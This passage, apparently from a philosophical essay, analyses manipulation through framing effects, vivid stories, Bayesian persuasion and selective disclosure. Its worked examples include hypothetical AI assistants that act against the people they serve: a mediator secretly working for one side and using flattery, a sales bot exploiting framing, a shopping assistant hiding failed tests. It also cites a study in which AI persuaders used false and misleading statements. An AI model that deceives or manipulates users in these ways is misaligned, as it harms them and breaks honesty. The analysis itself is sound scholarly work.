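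The information in a frame can also be poor evidence about the subject itself. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave people a report showing that girls and boys do equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which suggests that boys set the standard, and the other reversed the order. Participants were asked who was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't mention the comparisons when asked what had influenced them, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

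Participants who were better at working out what such sentences imply were also more likely to be swayed by them, so the effect seems to depend on a skill we normally want people to have. But people can understand an implication correctly and still give it too much weight. A writer's word order is weak evidence about children's ability, especially when the report itself contains evidence of equality.

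Other framing effects may carry no useful information. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) explains the effect of survival and mortality frames by saying that people don't necessarily recognise "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as the same outcome. *Framing Matters* (2026) links framing effects to loss aversion and selective attention, which could operate even if a computer had chosen the wording at random. Sher and McKenzie themselves say "we do not know" whether leaked information matters much when people choose between a certain result and a gamble, such as saving 200 of 600 lives for sure or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone.

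Choice data may not separate reasoning from bias either. In *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a frame adds to the value of whatever it highlights. When the options are otherwise equally attractive, the same equation describes customers who were indifferent until the frame swayed them and customers who knew nothing until the frame informed them. A sales bot that highlights a coat might be exploiting the first kind of customer and helping the second.

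### What the models leave out

The philosophical question of whether someone responded to reasons is separate from the question of whether they chose well. A worker who keeps an excellent default out of inertia makes the best choice available without responding to any reason for it. A customer who hurries because of a false deadline responds properly to what she believes but still loses money. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that AI researchers usually evaluate the results of reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, partly because results are easier to observe. Under such a measure, the worker's choice will count as good and the customer's as faulty.

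Modellers can also label a reason as a defect. Nofshin and colleagues describe people who skip physiotherapy as having "maladapted" parameters, relative to their stated goal of a healthy shoulder. One person might skip it because they ignore the future, and another because they find the exercises extremely unpleasant. Ignoring the future looks like a failure to respond to reasons. But unpleasantness is a reason not to exercise, and someone who has weighed it against a better shoulder may have sensibly decided to stop. An AI coach that persuades both people to continue corrects the first person's bias but may override the second person's judgment.

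Emotions are especially easy to misclassify. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, treats all systematic departures from the classical prediction as signs of limited computation. But people who turn down £10 out of £100 usually know that £10 is more than nothing. They are angry about the offer, and if it was insulting, their anger is a response to a reason. Such anger would meet Noggle's standard that emotions should fit the facts.

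Suppose an AI mediator secretly works for the player who made that offer, and it flatters the other player until her anger fades and she takes the £10. If we count only money, the mediator has cured her of a bias and left her £10 better off. If it had instead told her truthfully that most people offer far more, and she had refused, it would have cost her £10 by encouraging the same bias. We could reverse both judgments by adding a term for fairness to her utility function, as economists often do. But that means deciding that she wants fairness rather than that she is biased, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell which is true from her choices alone.

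## Using a bias to produce a true belief

A persuader can also set one bias against another, so that a person who was wrong ends up right. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. A man with no symptoms tests positive and asks a health assistant how likely he is to be ill. By Bayes' rule, the answer is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 9%.

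He thinks his chance of being ill is about 90%. He may have mistaken the test's detection rate for that chance, or he may have ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is. Treating illness and health as equally likely before the test gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.09) ≈ 91%, so the two mistakes lead to nearly the same number.

One AI assistant asks him to picture 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 test positive too. So only 9 of the 98 or so people with a positive result are ill, and he changes his estimate to 9%.

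Another assistant tells him true, vivid stories of false alarms and never mentions these figures. The first is about a teacher who wrote her will before a second test cleared her, and the next is about a father who sold his boat. The assistant keeps telling such stories until he says 9%, then stops. The stories probably work through the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

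In both versions he then books a second test. The definitions give these verdicts.

| What makes an influence manipulative | Counts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| It makes beliefs less accurate | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| It leaves the target worse off | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| It exploits a bias | Depends on whether an easier format uses a weakness | Manipulation |

The first two definitions can't separate the assistants, because the man ends up with the same belief and makes the same decision.

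### Whether an easier format uses a weakness

The assistant that used counts also adapted to the man's limitations, since it expected him to get the percentages wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. Read broadly, this proposal covers using counts, but it would also cover a teacher who draws a diagram for a pupil who struggles with algebra.

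Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who teaches laypeople and experts to use clearer representations of risk, would probably attribute the man's difficulty to the way the percentages presented the risk, which the counts fixed, rather than to a defect in his mind. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) objects to justifying nudges by people's lack of rationality. He thinks this puts all the blame on individuals and wrongly suggests that educating them is hopeless.

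Someone who already had the right answer would follow the counts and still say 9%. The stories cut the man's estimated odds of illness from 9 to 1 down to about 1 to 10, a factor of roughly 89. If they had the same effect on her, her estimate would fall to about 0.1%. If she were immune to the availability heuristic, they would hardly move her. So the stories work only on a listener who mistakes vividness for frequency, while the counts work on anyone who can follow them. This seems a good reason to say that the counts don't exploit a weakness, even though the assistant chose them with one in mind.

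### Nudging someone into knowledge

Some philosophers think the stories could give the man knowledge. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann (2021) discusses nudges that act on beliefs instead of choices. The nudger deliberately triggers automatic mental processes to make a belief more likely, without changing the facts presented or the person's ability to revise the belief later. Grundmann calls this epistemic nudging if it results in knowledge or a justified belief.

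Grundmann's main example is a charismatic party leader, John, whom a court has convicted of murder on overwhelming evidence. Loyal party members refuse to believe it. Alicia, the court's public relations manager, gives up arguing with them. She presents the trial in a way that makes John seem suspicious, and picks official photographs in which he looks unpleasant. Mia, one of the members, comes to dislike him and therefore believes he is guilty. Grundmann argues that Mia can now know that John is guilty, although her belief doesn't rest on the evidence.

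The argument relies on the theory that knowledge is safe belief. A belief is safe if the method that produced it would produce only true beliefs, both in the actual situation and in others that could easily have arisen. Mia's belief is unsafe if her method is "responding to how people frame a story", because people frame lies too, but it may well be safe if her method is "being steered by Alicia", because Alicia knows the truth, wants the members to believe it, and steers them reliably.

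To show that a method can include things outside a person's head, Grundmann describes a man who comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the clock. On even days the clock works. On odd days a demon stops it at 8:15 and restarts it later. The man is right every day, but Grundmann thinks he knows the time only on even days, and the clock is the only thing that differs. Grundmann admits that not everyone shares this judgment. He states his conclusion conditionally, since many philosophers think knowledge requires the believer to have good evidence or some skill.

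Even if Grundmann is right, Alicia's nudge may still be manipulation. He calls nudges like hers manipulative and says that whether anyone should use them is a separate question. A true belief could therefore be both knowledge and the product of manipulation.

### Would the same method have installed a falsehood?

We can apply Grundmann's idea to the health assistants by changing the facts. If the disease affected 10% of people, 90 of every 1,000 would be ill and test positive, and 81 would be healthy and test positive. A person who tested positive would then have a 90/171, or about 53%, chance of being ill. The table compares the two assistants with one that tells everybody the same reassuring stories. We assume that each method does exactly what it is designed to do.

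| Assistant | Estimate if 1% have the disease | Estimate if 10% have it and the assistant knows | Estimate if he learns of the 10% later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the counts | 9% | 53% | 53% |
| Tells stories until he reaches the right figure | 9% | 53% | 9% |
| Always tells the same reassuring stories | 9% | 9% | 9% |

All three assistants are accurate in the original case, so a tester who looks only at that case can't tell them apart. The one that always reassures people is right by coincidence, like the stopped clock, and testing it on a second disease is enough to show this. The assistant that aims at the correct figure passes this test, and it meets Grundmann's conditions if its information about the figure is reliable.

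The storytelling technique could easily have given the man a false belief. A few more stories about false alarms might have lowered his estimate to 1%, and stories about people who ignored a positive result and died might have kept it at 90%, even if every story was true. An assistant can also mislead with counts, but at least in this example it would have to get a number wrong, and he could look that number up.

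So the answer depends on whether the assistant and its aim count as part of the method. For a developer, that should depend partly on how hard the aim is to change. If a clinic that sells surgery can change the target from 9% to 60% with one line of instructions, the man's belief is true largely because the clinic has chosen not to do so.

### Whether the stories give him a reason

All this assumes that the stories bypass reasoning. Levy (2019) argues in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes that evolved to respond to them. The stories might carry information, as defaults and frames can. Because the assistant reports so many false alarms, the man could infer that it thinks they are common.

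Levy discusses an experiment in which 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan for a hypothetical patient. When other specialists read that someone had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it, compared with the 46% or so expected if the earlier order had made no difference. The researchers attributed this gap to a bias towards leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, an explanation that also fits the figures.

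Experiments on political corrections are a closer match, because they concern true beliefs that people resist. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, reports that corrections of myths about Barack Obama's policies worked on conservatives when the news channel and think tank behind the correction were both conservative, but not when both were liberal. In another experiment, corrections from Republicans of myths about Obama's health reform worked on people from both parties. Levy thinks that choosing a Republican messenger for this reason gives people real evidence, though it could seem to exploit partisan bias. Politicians, he argues, seldom correct a myth that helps their own side unless the correction is true. He calls such methods "nudges to reason".

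This defence works better for the choice of messenger than for the stories. Even if the man learns from the stories that false alarms are common, he can't learn from them whether false alarms make up half of positive results or nine-tenths. He arrived at 9% because the assistant stopped giving him stories at that point.

Grundmann (2021), in *Reply to My Critics*, adds that Levy has to show that a rational process actually produces these effects, not just that one could. Grundmann doubts that one usually does, because many of the effects persist when people have information that should cancel them. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants had to say which of three lines matched another line. When the experimenter's confederates gave an obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with them 37% of the time. In another experiment, more people paid for their coffee when a large picture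 of watching eyes hung behind the machine, although nobody was watching.

Neither result settles the matter, because people can agree with a group aloud without believing it, and paying for coffee isn't a belief. Grundmann calls his own judgment tentative and wants more research. The experiments also create a difficulty for him. More persistent effects would strengthen his case against Levy, but they would also fit his definition of a nudge less well, since it requires that the person can still revise the belief in light of evidence.

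Researchers could run a similar experiment with the stories by telling some people that a computer had drawn the stories at random from an archive of only false alarms. The selection would then give no evidence of how common false alarms are. If vivid stories still lowered people's estimates more than dull ones did, availability would be the more likely explanation.

An assistant can also use stories and counts together. Suppose the man is too frightened to take in any numbers, so the assistant calms him with one story about a false alarm and then goes through the counts. Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in *Reply to Grundmann*, point out that a nudge can help bring about a belief that still rests on evidence. Grundmann accepts that this is possible but thinks it is unusual. Alicia's photographs would have convinced Mia even if Mia had never had any evidence of John's guilt. By the same check,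 if the man would have reached 9% without seeing the counts, his belief probably doesn't rest on them.

### A correct target and a wrong reason

Under Noggle's 1996 account, the storytelling assistant is probably not manipulating, because it aims at 9% and believes that figure is correct. Noggle calls well-meant influence of this kind "non-rational counselling". The assistant that always reassures people is harder to judge, because we would need to know whether it has any view about the right figure.

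*Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) applies a similar test to nudges that draw attention to something. Such a nudge is manipulative if it makes a fact stand out more than its importance warrants. False alarms deserve most of the man's attention because they make up about 89 of every 98 positive results, but the teacher's will and the father's boat deserve none.

Whether the assistant manipulates the man depends on what we count as a faulty belief. Noggle's standards of truth and relevance don't require a belief to rest on good evidence. If we added that requirement, the man's belief would be faulty despite being true, and an assistant that knew this would be manipulating him. Gorin likewise concluded that the doctor manipulated the depressed patient, although the doctor's framing served as "a kind of proxy for the rational capacities".

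Renzo's account is less favourable to the storyteller, because it covers people who do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason. The account concerns action, so it applies to the man's booking of a second test, which is a sensible step at 9%. After the counts, he books the test because most positive results are false, but after the stories he books it because he keeps thinking about the teacher, which looks like the wrong reason.

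But Renzo also requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with someone's efforts to respond to reasons. Grundmann imagines a woman called Judith whose biases stop her from responding to the evidence she already has. If the man is like Judith and has twice dismissed the counts, it is less clear what the stories interfere with. They may even leave him closer to responding well than before. If the assistant went straight to the stories because they were quicker, it is easier to say that the assistant interfered, since the man might have understood the counts.

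Good reasoning doesn't remove every worry either. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well while being nudged, but that designers can exploit this by relying on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. For example, an insurer might offer the counts only because patients who understand them make fewer expensive claims.

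### Defending and updating the belief

Suppose a friend tells the man that the test catches 90% of cases, so he must have a 90% chance of being ill. The man can explain the friend's mistake if he learned the answer from the counts. If he learned it from stories, he can only repeat them, and a friend who knows somebody who died of the disease may persuade him to believe the 90% figure again.

This is a real difference, but it can't be what makes the stories manipulative. If a doctor had simply told him "about 9%" and he had believed her, he couldn't have defended the figure either. Levy makes a similar point about climate change. Most people couldn't refute a moderately skilled sceptic but may still know the sceptic is wrong.

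The last column of the table raises the same problem. If the man learns that his family history increases the base rate to 10%, he can work out the new answer if he was given the counts, but he stays at 9% if he heard the stories. The doctor's patient also stays at 9% until he asks again, but he knows the figure came from her, so he knows whom to ask and that she may not have considered his family history. The man who heard the stories probably thinks 9% is his own judgment. He doesn't know what it is based on, so he can't tell which facts would make it out of date.

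A tester could look for this difference by giving people a second problem with new numbers and no assistant. Those who had learned to use the counts should do better, while those who had heard only stories should do about as badly as before and be just as vulnerable to the next storyteller. Grundmann concedes that a benevolent nudger misses a chance to make people more resistant to manipulation. The test would measure what people had learned, but a low score wouldn't prove that anyone had manipulated them, since the doctor's patient would do badly too.

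We could distinguish the storyteller from the doctor by having the assistant explain afterwards: "I told you those stories to bring your estimate down, and I stopped at 9% because that is the correct figure." If the man trusts the assistant, he now has the same kind of reason as the doctor's patient, and his estimate should stay at 9%. If he had already refused to believe the figure when the assistant simply told him, his estimate may return to 90% after the explanation.

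## Selective disclosure of true information

The health assistant's stories about false alarms were all true, but it chose them from many true stories it could have told the man. Economists model this kind of persuasion with a listener who has no biases and knows exactly how the speaker chooses what to tell her. Even so, the speaker can get her to do what he wants far more often than she would if she knew all the facts.

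### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

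If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody, because the 30% chance of guilt is below the 50% she needs to convict. If he runs an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that sometimes points to guilt when the defendant is innocent.

To find it, suppose every investigation ends in a report of either guilt or innocence. The prosecutor should make sure that all guilty defendants get a report of guilt, because this adds convictions and also makes such reports more credible. Let q be the share of innocent defendants who get one too. After a report of guilt, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty should be

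0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so q can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he chooses 3/7, and the judge convicts

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

or 60% of defendants. (At exactly 0.5 she doesn't mind which verdict she gives, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. A prosecutor who didn't want to rely on this could make q slightly smaller.)

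For every 100 defendants, the three investigations give these results.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70 |
| Finds the truth every time | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70 |

On average, the prosecutor leaves the judge's belief in guilt unchanged. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 after a report of guilt, which she gets 60% of the time, and at 0 after a report of innocence. Her average belief is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. This holds for any investigation if the listener updates correctly. Multiplying the chance of each report by the chance of guilt given that report gives the share of defendants who are guilty and get that report. Adding these shares counts every guilty defendant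 exactly once, so the total must be 30%. Intuitively, if the judge expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes only when her belief that the defendant is guilty reaches 0.5. When a report lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0, he loses nothing, since she would have acquitted anyway. These reports of innocence allow the other reports to raise her belief to 0.5. A more demanding judge would get better information out of him. If she convicted only at 0.9, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases (0.3 / 0.9), and about 97% of her verdicts would be correct.

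Whether the judge is worse off depends on the comparison, as it does with counterfactual harm. Compared with an investigation that always finds the truth, the prosecutor's investigation doubles convictions and lowers the judge's accuracy from 100% to 70%. Compared with no investigation, it raises the conviction rate from 0% to 60% and leaves her accuracy at 70%, but she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. The model assumes that she considers these mistakes equally bad, though the defendants presumably would not.

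### Whether the prosecutor manipulated the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". Most of the philosophical criteria wouldn't count this as manipulation.

| What makes an influence manipulative | Did he manipulate her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It bypasses her reasoning | No | The report affects her only because she works out what it means |
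| It stops her choosing well by her own beliefs and values | No | At 50%, convicting is as good a choice as acquitting |
| It leads her away from what all the reasons support, known or unknown | In 30 cases out of 100 | She convicts an innocent person whom she would have acquitted |
| It gives her a faulty mental state | No | Given the report, 50% is the right belief |
| It puts her under pressure | No | She pays nothing for acquitting |
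| It is hidden | No | She knows his method and his aim |
| It exploits a bias | No | She has none |
| He doesn't care whether it shows her reasons | Probably | He cares only about convictions |

The conclusion about the 30 innocent people comes from Gorin's wide reading, and it is hard to accept as it stands. If an honest forecast of a 50% chance of rain leads someone to carry an umbrella on a sunny day, the forecaster hasn't manipulated them. The prosecutor differs from the forecaster because he could have found out more and preferred not to, but this is a fact about his motives and doesn't affect how well the judge reasons.

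Klenk's account, on which manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons, does look at motives, but it doesn't give a completely clear answer. The prosecutor would happily use an uninformative investigation if it produced as many convictions, which suggests that he is careless in Klenk's sense. No such investigation exists, though, because this judge convicts only on real evidence. Dughmi and Xu (2016) point out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that if a prosecutor claimed guilt every time, a judge who knew this would ignore him and acquit. Because the judge reasons well, the prosecutor has to be informative, whatever he cares about.

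Noggle's 1996 account most easily clears the prosecutor of manipulation. In the model, he learns nothing that the judge doesn't, so after a report of guilt he also thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. He isn't trying to make her believe anything he thinks is false.

If this is manipulation, it is probably what Noggle calls situational manipulation, because the prosecutor arranged what evidence would exist and let the judge respond to it sensibly. The 30 innocent defendants have the strongest complaint. They can say that a prosecutor ought to look for the truth, even if they find nothing wrong with how he influenced the judge.

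### One good result out of three

Suppose a customer thinks a water filter is equally likely to be good or bad. A test comes out favourable 60% of the time if the filter is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. The store runs three tests, and its shopping assistant tells her about one favourable result without mentioning the other two tests.

A customer who assumes that there was only one test will update to

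(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60.

But the assistant could have made the same statement whenever at least one of the three tests was favourable. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for a good filter and 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 for a bad one, so the right answer is

0.936 / (0.936 + 0.784) ≈ 0.54.

Economists would call a customer who ends up at 0.60 naive and one who ends up at 0.54 sophisticated. This is what each would believe in every case, assuming the assistant stays silent when all three tests go badly.

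| Favourable tests | How often | Naive customer | Sophisticated customer | Someone who sees all three results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 14% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Two | 36% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| One | 36% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| None | 14% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

When only one test was favourable, the naive customer becomes more confident in the filter, although the full results count against it. Her error grows with the number of tests. If the store ran twenty tests and reported one success, she would still put the probability at 0.60, when it should be about 0.50 because almost any filter would pass at least one of twenty tests.

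The sophisticated customer's average belief is 0.50, as it must be. The naive customer's is 0.86 × 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.50, or about 0.59. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) likewise note in *The Value of Context* that average belief generally moves away from the prior when an evaluator takes selected facts at face value. A tester could treat it as a warning sign if an assistant's customers believe on average that 59% of filters are good when only 50% are, though customers who were too optimistic to begin with would produce the same gap.

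Selective reporting can also leave a naive customer worse off than if the assistant had said nothing. Suppose she gains £45 by buying a good filter and loses £55 by buying a bad one, so she should buy only if she thinks the probability that the filter is good is at least 0.55. She buys whenever the assistant reports a success, and loses £0.50 on average. If she saw all three results, she would buy half the time and gain £4.90 on average. The sophisticated customer never buys on the basis of the assistant's report, so she neither gains nor loses. Similarly, the judge can't do worse on average than she would with no investigation, because she can always ignore the report.

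Selective disclosure has limits even with a naive audience. Iakovlev and Liang model a person who tells an evaluator, such as a doctor, some facts about himself. Even if he reveals the set of facts that helps him most, the expected benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of facts that might matter grows. This result depends on assumptions about what he knows, including that he can't tell in advance which of the less usual facts predict the outcome. It doesn't protect the filter customer, who relies on one of only three test results.

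### What changes when she doesn't notice

Unlike the judge, the naive customer has a false belief. She thinks the result she heard about was the only one. The store counts as manipulative under several criteria that the prosecutor did not meet. One is that her mental state is faulty. Noggle's 1996 account also applies if the store knows that two of the tests failed, because it then knows that 0.40 would be a reasonable belief and is trying to get her to believe 0.60.

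The influence is also hidden, and more than half of it depends on being hidden. The report raises her belief by 10 points if she doesn't know that the store ran three tests and picked a good one, and by 4.4 points if she does.

The naive customer can complain that the store used her trust in the report to mislead her. The judge can't say this about the prosecutor, because she had already taken everything he was doing into account. This seems to be the main moral difference between the two cases, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. A naive customer who happens to hear about a filter with two favourable results ends up with exactly the right belief, but the store would have told her the same thing if the other two tests had failed.

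The store might reply that it only kept quiet. Cohen discusses the difference between deceiving people and keeping them in the dark, and quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide it. If the customer asked how the filter did in testing, she could reasonably expect to hear about all the tests. A shop-window poster mentioning the favourable result creates a weaker expectation, because people know that posters are advertisements.

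An assistant might also give a one-sided selection of facts without intending to. If a manufacturer publishes only its good results, an assistant that searches the web will find only those and may conclude that there are no others. The customer ends up with the same false belief, but the manufacturer has misled her, and the assistant has made an honest mistake.

### Private tests and suspicious customers

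In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can't conceal a result once he has it. They think this assumption is a fair approximation where the law requires disclosure, and cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused. The assumption also fits registered drug trials and public taste tests.

Companies can often run further tests in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, model a sender who commits to one public experiment, then runs extra experiments in secret and reveals only the favorable results. They mention that about 41% of the 4,209 trials that had to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year.

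In their main example, the receiver has three options. For example, a hospital might order no scanners if it thinks the chance they work well is below one third, two if the chance is from one third to two thirds, and three if it is higher. The manufacturer wants to sell as many as possible. If the hospital starts out doubtful, the manufacturer's best public test sometimes raises the hospital's estimate to exactly one third, which is just enough for it to order two.

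But the hospital will then wonder why it hasn't heard more. A manufacturer that could run another test would do so and announce a good result, hoping to sell a third scanner. Its silence is therefore mildly bad news, so the hospital's belief falls below one third and it orders nothing. Dai and colleagues show that the sender can't do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender if it could gain from this sort of selective disclosure and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver knows the number, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative experiments and publishing every result.

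By this reasoning, the prosecutor loses nothing. The judge already convicts after a report of guilt, and after a report of innocence she is certain the defendant is innocent. Secret evidence couldn't help the prosecutor in either case, so the judge has no reason to infer anything from his silence.

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the public experiment too. Their sender does what the filter store did, repeating a test in private and showing one good result, but the receiver knows this and allows for it. In their example, half of products are good and the buyer needs to be 75% sure. Suppose that after each test there is a 50% chance that the seller can run another. The seller can then use a test that every good product passes and 20% of bad ones pass. One pass would normally justify a belief of 0.83. Because the seller may have tried several times,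 a third of bad products end up with a pass to show, and the buyer's belief is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

The buyer buys two thirds of the time, just as often as if the seller had publicly committed to an ideal test. The seller has to use a stricter test to make up for the buyer's suspicion.

These results differ partly because the two papers make different assumptions about how a receiver may interpret an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows her to believe almost anything then, while Dai and colleagues allow far fewer beliefs.

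Their seller and the filter store behave in the same way, but the seller's buyer expects the repeated testing and allows for it, so the buyer isn't misled. The store misleads a customer who doesn't expect repeated testing. A tester who looks only at what the seller and the store did can't tell the two cases apart.

Audiences often know less than the buyer in this model. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) considers a used-car dealer whose customers see only what share of his cars he passes. As with the defendants, 30% of the cars are good, and the dealer promises to pass all of these and 3/7 of the bad ones. But an unsold good car is worth more to him than an unsold bad one, so he has a reason to secretly fail every good car and pass bad ones in their place. The pass rate is still 60%, but every car he sells is now bad. Customers who foresee this buy nothing. The prosecutor has no reason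 to make a similar swap, because a conviction is worth the same to him whether or not the defendant is guilty.

### Acting on what people remember

A persuader can also select from evidence the target already has. If the shopping assistant asks a customer whether she remembers the last time she got soaked, it gives her no new information about coats, but she may think of wet days and forget the dry ones.

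In *Memory Manipulation*, Leung (2026) models a persuader who makes favourable memories easier to recall and unfavourable ones harder. The target knows this and corrects for it. In the simplest version, she has one memory, which has, say, an 80% chance of pointing to the truth. She starts at even odds and would normally recall the memory 60% of the time. The persuader raises this to 90% for a favourable memory and lowers it to 30% for an unfavourable one.

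| What she recalls | Chance without the persuader | Chance with the persuader | Belief without | Belief with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable memory | 30% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| An unfavourable memory | 30% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.275 |

The persuader makes the person being persuaded more likely to form a favourable belief. But if she recalls nothing, her belief becomes less favourable, because she reasons that a favourable memory would probably have come to mind by now, so she probably doesn't have one. Her average belief is 0.50 with or without the persuader.

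Leung finds that the tactic backfires on people who have few memories of a subject and works on those who have many. It can make someone with a great many memories almost certain of something false, because the target in this model doesn't know how much she has failed to recall.

Leung also considers a politician who can publish evidence or appeal to a voter's memory. If the voter is hard to convince, the politician publishes strong evidence but replaces weak evidence with an appeal to memory. If she is even harder to convince, he publishes nothing. A watchdog that checked his claims would find few errors because he would make few claims.

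The model probably overestimates people's ability to correct for what they happen to recall. Someone who relied on the availability heuristic without correcting for it would be in the same position as the naive filter customer.

### Misleading truths

Someone who wants to keep a traveller at home might similarly tell them about recent plane crashes, all of which happened. A traveller who took the reports as a fair sample of flights would badly overestimate the danger, but few people would make exactly that mistake, since everybody knows that most planes land safely. The reports are more likely to frighten the traveller because the crashes are vivid and stay in mind. Saying "I picked these to frighten you" would correct a mistaken inference about the sample, but the traveller might well still be afraid.

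Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a news channel that implies a group is unusually criminal by reporting an endless series of crimes by its members. Suppose the group makes up 10% of a town and commits 100 of the town's 1,000 crimes a year, which is the same rate per person as everyone else. A channel that reports all 100 and none of the other 900 will have a new story every three or four days. Each report can be accurate even though it leaves out the other 900 crimes and the size of the group. Viewers who know that the channel would run such stories whatever the crime rate should learn as little from them as the judge would from a prosecutor who always claims guilt.

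Tarsney also mentions truths that imply something false. A politician who knows that a plan will raise everyone's taxes might say that "some people may have to pay higher taxes". Cohen would call this deception, because he thinks a speaker also communicates what competent listeners will take a statement to mean. If a speaker deliberately causes a false belief while communicating only truths, Cohen calls it manipulation but not deception. For example, one shop announces a 3% surcharge for credit cards, while its neighbour advertises the same difference as a discount for cash. Most customers wrongly conclude that the neighbour is cheaper.

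Cohen thinks deception is normally the more serious wrong, because we have a duty not to tell people falsehoods but at most a weaker duty to make sure they reason well about the truths we tell them. But the two wrongs can be hard to tell apart. The filter store's statement "It passed a laboratory test" implies something false if it answers a question about how the testing went, but may imply nothing false on a poster. The news channel also seems to have done something worse than fail to help its viewers reason well, since it searched for stories that would mislead them.

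Persuaders commonly mislead people with true statements, but mostly alongside false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares human and AI persuaders, some of whom argued for wrong answers. The AI made misleading but true statements in 37% of its conversations and false statements in 51%. For humans, the figures were 25% and 49%. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones. These persuaders apparently had little reason to avoid lying, so the figures may not apply to a company that fears being sued.

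Conversations with misleading statements had 1.58 times the odds of success after allowing for other tactics, and flattery was the only other tactic linked to higher odds. But the judges agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category, with scores of about 0.4 on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that trained an assistant to avoid such statements would have to rely on labels with about this level of agreement.

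### Editing and manipulating

Nobody can say everything, so a definition that counted all selection as manipulation would cover all speech. Disclosing more isn't always better, either. Cohen notes that a doctor can confuse a patient by disclosing far too much before an operation. He also thinks it would be comic for a drug company to try to disclose how its pill's colour, size, brand name and packaging might each affect buyers.

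*RCMN* (2026) defines misleading messages by their result. A message is misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the relevant evidence and context warrant, whether or not its statements are true. For the naive filter customer who hears about the only success out of three, the difference is 0.60 minus 0.40, or 20 points. For the judge, the difference is zero if the relevant evidence is what the investigation found. The definition works well as a measure of how misled somebody is, but it gives the same score to a store that hid two failures and an assistant that never knew about them.

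To separate these cases, we need to know how the speaker chose which facts to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the worry that even accurate information might manipulate people through how it is selected. Its example is a nutrition label, which may lead shoppers to choose food for their health instead of its taste. The label does favour health, but every packet has to list the same things, and whoever designed the list didn't know whether it would help or hurt a particular cereal. By contrast, a manufacturer that prints "high in fibre" on the front, but would have printed "low in sugar" if that had been more flattering, chooses each fact because it encourages people to buy the cereal.

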